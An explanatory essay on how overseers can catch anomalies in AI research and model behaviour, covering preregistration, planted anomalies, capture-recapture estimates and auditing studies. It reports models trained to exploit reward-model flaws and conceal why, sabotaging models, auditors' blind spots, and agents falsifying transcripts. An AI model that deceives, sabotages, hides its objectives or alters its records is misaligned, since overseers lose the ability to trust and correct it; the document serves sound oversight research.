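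Writing a prediction down may not make its author feel any more surprised by the result, so someone else, or a program, should compare the two. A common argument for preregistration is that people who have seen a result persuade themselves that they expected it. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preregistration reduces this bias, using 351 people who presented posters at conferences. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that the correlation between preregistering a study and finding its results expected afterwards was −0.01.

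*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for extending preregistration to experiments that study AI agents. Extra runs cost so little that researchers can try many set-ups and report one, and the published result won't show that they tried the others.

A prediction can only help an agent notice unexpected changes in the things it mentions. If an agent predicts that its method will halve sycophancy, and it does, the prediction won't reveal that the model has also become hostile on an unrelated subject. Agents should therefore also predict what will stay the same. If the agents that Chen and colleagues studied had predicted no change in instruction following, a program could have flagged that the score fell in all ten winning models. Writing such predictions takes an agent almost no effort. Checking the results that contradict them takes more work, because there may be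 many. In the laboratories that Dunbar's team observed, more than half of the results contradicted a prediction.

### Readers who don't share the project's assumptions

A reader who sees the evidence without the project's account of it may recognise an anomaly more easily, as fresh copies of a model did with plots and with signs of the real internet. But such a reader can't know what is normal for the project. One solution is for the reader to describe the evidence first and only then compare the description with the written prediction, which takes two passes instead of one.

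Reviewers built on different models also help recognise anomalies, because copies of one model may share blind spots. The best available evidence concerns different tools rather than different models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 look for the behaviours. When the agent could only chat with the models, it found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs, and a tendency to withhold information that might harm animals in 60 of 64. When it could also read summaries of tests by the auditing tool Petri, it found the deference in 41 runs and the withholding in 37.

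Over all 14 behaviours, the summaries slightly lowered the agent's success rate, from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. But a team that used only the better set-up, without summaries, would find deference less than half as often as with them. The drawbacks of using another developer's model as a second reader include showing confidential transcripts to a competitor or relying on an open model that may be less capable.

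### Time for open exploration

Exploration helps a team look at more of the record and can produce events that a targeted project never would. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave agents 21 data sets without any research question. The agents could test 500 hypotheses on each, and the software steered them toward areas that had already produced surprises.

The software measures surprise by asking a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the test result. If the model says "true" k₁ times out of n before and k₂ times out of n afterwards, its average belief moves from

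(1 + k₁) / (2 + n) to (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n).

A result counts as surprising if this average crosses 0.5. With ten answers each time, a change from 3 to 9 counts because it moves the average from 0.33 to 0.59, but a change from 0 to 9 moves it only from 0.08 to 0.45. The formula includes the earlier answers in the later average, so a result that overturns a unanimous belief, which would be among the most interesting anomalies, registers only if the model reverses itself completely.

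With the same budget, this method found 5 to 29 percent more surprising results than other search methods, and about two-thirds of its surprising results also surprised experts. This is good evidence that software can steer a search toward surprises. It doesn't show that the surprises were important, and none of them concerned AI safety.

Setting aside some attempts for exploration may lower the best score only slightly. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, using 15 of those attempts to explore would lower the expected best score by about 0.04 standard deviations. The true loss could be larger because real agents learn from earlier attempts, but the last few attempts at raising a score probably add little.

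### Records that keep what doesn't fit

NASA's ozone software deleted outliers. Keeping odd results instead helps with the first step and the last, since nobody can follow up a deleted result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls for a complete record of where each result of an automated scientist comes from. Storing such records is easy compared with finding the time to read them. They must also be kept where the agents can't alter them, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

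SciLink, a materials science system from Yao and colleagues (August 2025), tries to make use of observations unrelated to the original question. Its agents analyse a microscope image or a set of spectra and turn everything they observe into specific claims. They then search the literature for earlier reports of each claim and score it from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (groundbreaking). The system can also suggest a simulation or a follow-up experiment.

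Yao and colleagues show three examples. Lines of missing sulphur atoms in a thin crystal scored 2, as did patterns of light from an organic semiconductor. Two claims about disordered graphene scored 3, and one of them came from a human expert's hint. The team used these examples to show how the system works and doesn't present any of them as a new discovery. They also warn that the agents sometimes read too much into data, and that the literature search can't process figures. A proper test would need a lot of unpublished data, which the team didn't have.

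A novelty score is an imperfect way to find anomalies. A claim can be new because it is too trivial to publish. In AI safety, almost any observation about a model released last week would be new. An overseer would need to know whether the observation conflicts with what people expected of the model, and a literature search alone can't settle that.

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, published in July 2026 in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), mainly addresses the explaining away of anomalies. An agent must register each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It must also certify that a computed result is trustworthy before that result counts. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. The software adds every step to a permanent log.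 An agent can still dismiss an awkward result as unreliable, but an overseer can find the dismissal in the log.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about why a simulation favors certain crystal structures. An agent based on GPT-5.5 proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses for each question and reached a decision on all of them. Its confidence in one textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in the replacement it proposed fell from 0.58 to 0.18. A similar agent without the protocol spent 83 percent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. That contrast is partly built in, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording updates. The experiment didn't measure whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

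Every hypothesis that the agent first rated above 0.7 ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high ratings only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested the highly rated ones severely enough. If ten independent hypotheses each had a 0.8 probability of being true, the chance of all ten being true would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. But the agent made many of its hypotheses by merging earlier ones, so they weren't independent, and the clean record doesn't prove that the testing was weak. A better test would be to give the agent a plausible but false hypothesis with a rating of 0.8 and see whether it discovers that the hypothesis is false.

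The protocol also has no obvious place for an observation that doesn't bear on any of the registered hypotheses. SciLink starts from such observations, so the two approaches could complement each other.

### Planted anomalies

To tell whether a remedy works, a team has to know how much its readers miss. Airport security has the same problem, so some screening systems insert pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Supervisors know how many were inserted and can count how many a screener misses.

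Suppose a team hides 40 anomalies in its transcripts and the readers flag 28 of them, a detection rate of 70 percent. If the same readers also flag 14 real anomalies, the team can estimate that there are 14/0.7 = 20 real anomalies and that the readers missed 6. With only 40 planted cases, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent, which would put the total number of real anomalies between 17 and 26.

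This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that real anomalies are as easy to see as planted ones. Somebody had to think of each planted anomaly, and real anomalies that nobody has thought of are presumably harder to recognise. Planting also makes anomalies more common, which may keep readers alert. That is useful, but the measured miss rate would then apply only while the planting continues. The team needs to keep a secret list of what it planted, or a fake anomaly could end up in someone's results.

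### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In auditing exercises, researchers plant the anomaly in a model instead of a transcript. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that learned of 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it then exploited the other 5 too. The company also trained it not to admit why it did this.

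Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three discovered that it was trying to please reward models, and a single researcher on the best-performing team found the key training data in 90 minutes. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data.

The teams knew there was something to find. After a period of free investigation, Anthropic also told them about one of the model's odd behaviours and asked for the cause. An overseer of an ordinary training run gets neither hint. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people can trace a known anomaly to its source, but weak evidence that they would have noticed it without the hints.

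AI agents have since taken over much of the searching. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The models in *AuditBench* were harder to audit, partly because most had been trained not to admit their behaviours. With chat alone, an agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Success also depended on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. A miss rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be badly wrong for another.

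Those success rates are also generous, because the agent made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any was right. The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, which a person would have to check in a real audit.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues also included harmless models. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and left two without such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every one correctly, but gave the two harmless models up to a 50 percent chance of being saboteurs. The automated auditor's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

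The automated auditor had almost always spotted the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but missed it when it combined those notes. If 1 percent of conversations score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which nobody would notice. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A score for bizarre behaviour, which didn't require anyone to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, proved particularly useful. However, this was an easy case because the saboteurs made no effort to hide.

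Adding more readers doesn't necessarily catch the flaws that others miss. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human and AI readers together never fully identified 13 of 33 flaws planted in safety research.

### What two searches can reveal about a third

A team can also estimate what it missed without planting anything, by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists use this method to count fish. If one search finds n₁ anomalies, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

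N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the two searches find 20 and 15 anomalies, with 10 in common. The second search found 10 of the first search's 20, so it seems to catch about half. If its 15 finds are half of the total, there are 30 anomalies. Together the searches found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves 5 unseen. Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. With 8 in common instead of 10, the estimated total would rise to 37.5.

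Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If neither search can detect another 20 anomalies, the counts and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but there are really 50 anomalies, and 25 are unseen.

The same thing happens when some anomalies are merely harder to see. Imagine 20 obvious anomalies that each search catches with probability 0.9, and 40 subtle ones that each search catches with probability 0.1. On average, each search finds 18 + 4 = 22, and the two searches share 16.2 + 0.4 = 16.6. The formula gives a total of about 29, but the real total is 60. The team would believe it had missed one or two anomalies when it had missed more than 30. Two copies of the same model would produce this kind of false reassurance because they tend to find the same things easy.

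Other errors push the estimate up. Searches that specialise in different anomalies overlap less than chance would predict, as the two *AuditBench* set-ups might. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 5 of the finds unique to the first search and all 5 unique to the second were false, the correct estimate would be 15 × 10 / 10 = 15, half the original. The team must therefore check the finds before counting them.

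Planted anomalies can show whether two searches are independent. Two independent searches that each miss 30 of 100 planted cases should have about 9 misses in common. If they have 25 in common, they share a large blind spot, and the team shouldn't trust the formula.

### Choosing which anomalies to pursue

Remedies that catch more anomalies also tend to produce more false leads. One tool in *AuditBench* altered the target model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. This often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. The agent's success rate was 22.3 percent with the tool and 35.5 percent without it.

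Repeating the experiment is an easy first check. It eliminated nearly half of the odd results that Dunbar's scientists followed up, though it works less well for rare behaviour.

A team could rank the remaining anomalies by multiplying the chance that each one matters by how much it would matter, then dividing by the hours needed to check it. Suppose a hostile answer has a 2 percent chance of mattering, a value of 1,000 if it does, and a two-hour check. It scores 10 per hour. A drift in the length of answers, with a 20 percent chance of mattering, a value of 10 and a four-hour check, scores 0.5. The team should check the hostile answer first, even though it is less likely to matter.

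This method is weak because its numbers are guesses that depend on the same expectations that hide anomalies. A team can partly protect itself by checking a random sample of the anomalies it has dismissed. At ten minutes each, 50 checks take a little over eight hours. If one of the 50 is real, a pile of 1,000 dismissed anomalies probably contains around 20 real ones, although the uncertainty is large. If none is real, the pile could still contain as many as 60. Someone other than the original reviewer should do the checking, preferably a person or model that hasn't seen the reason for the dismissal.
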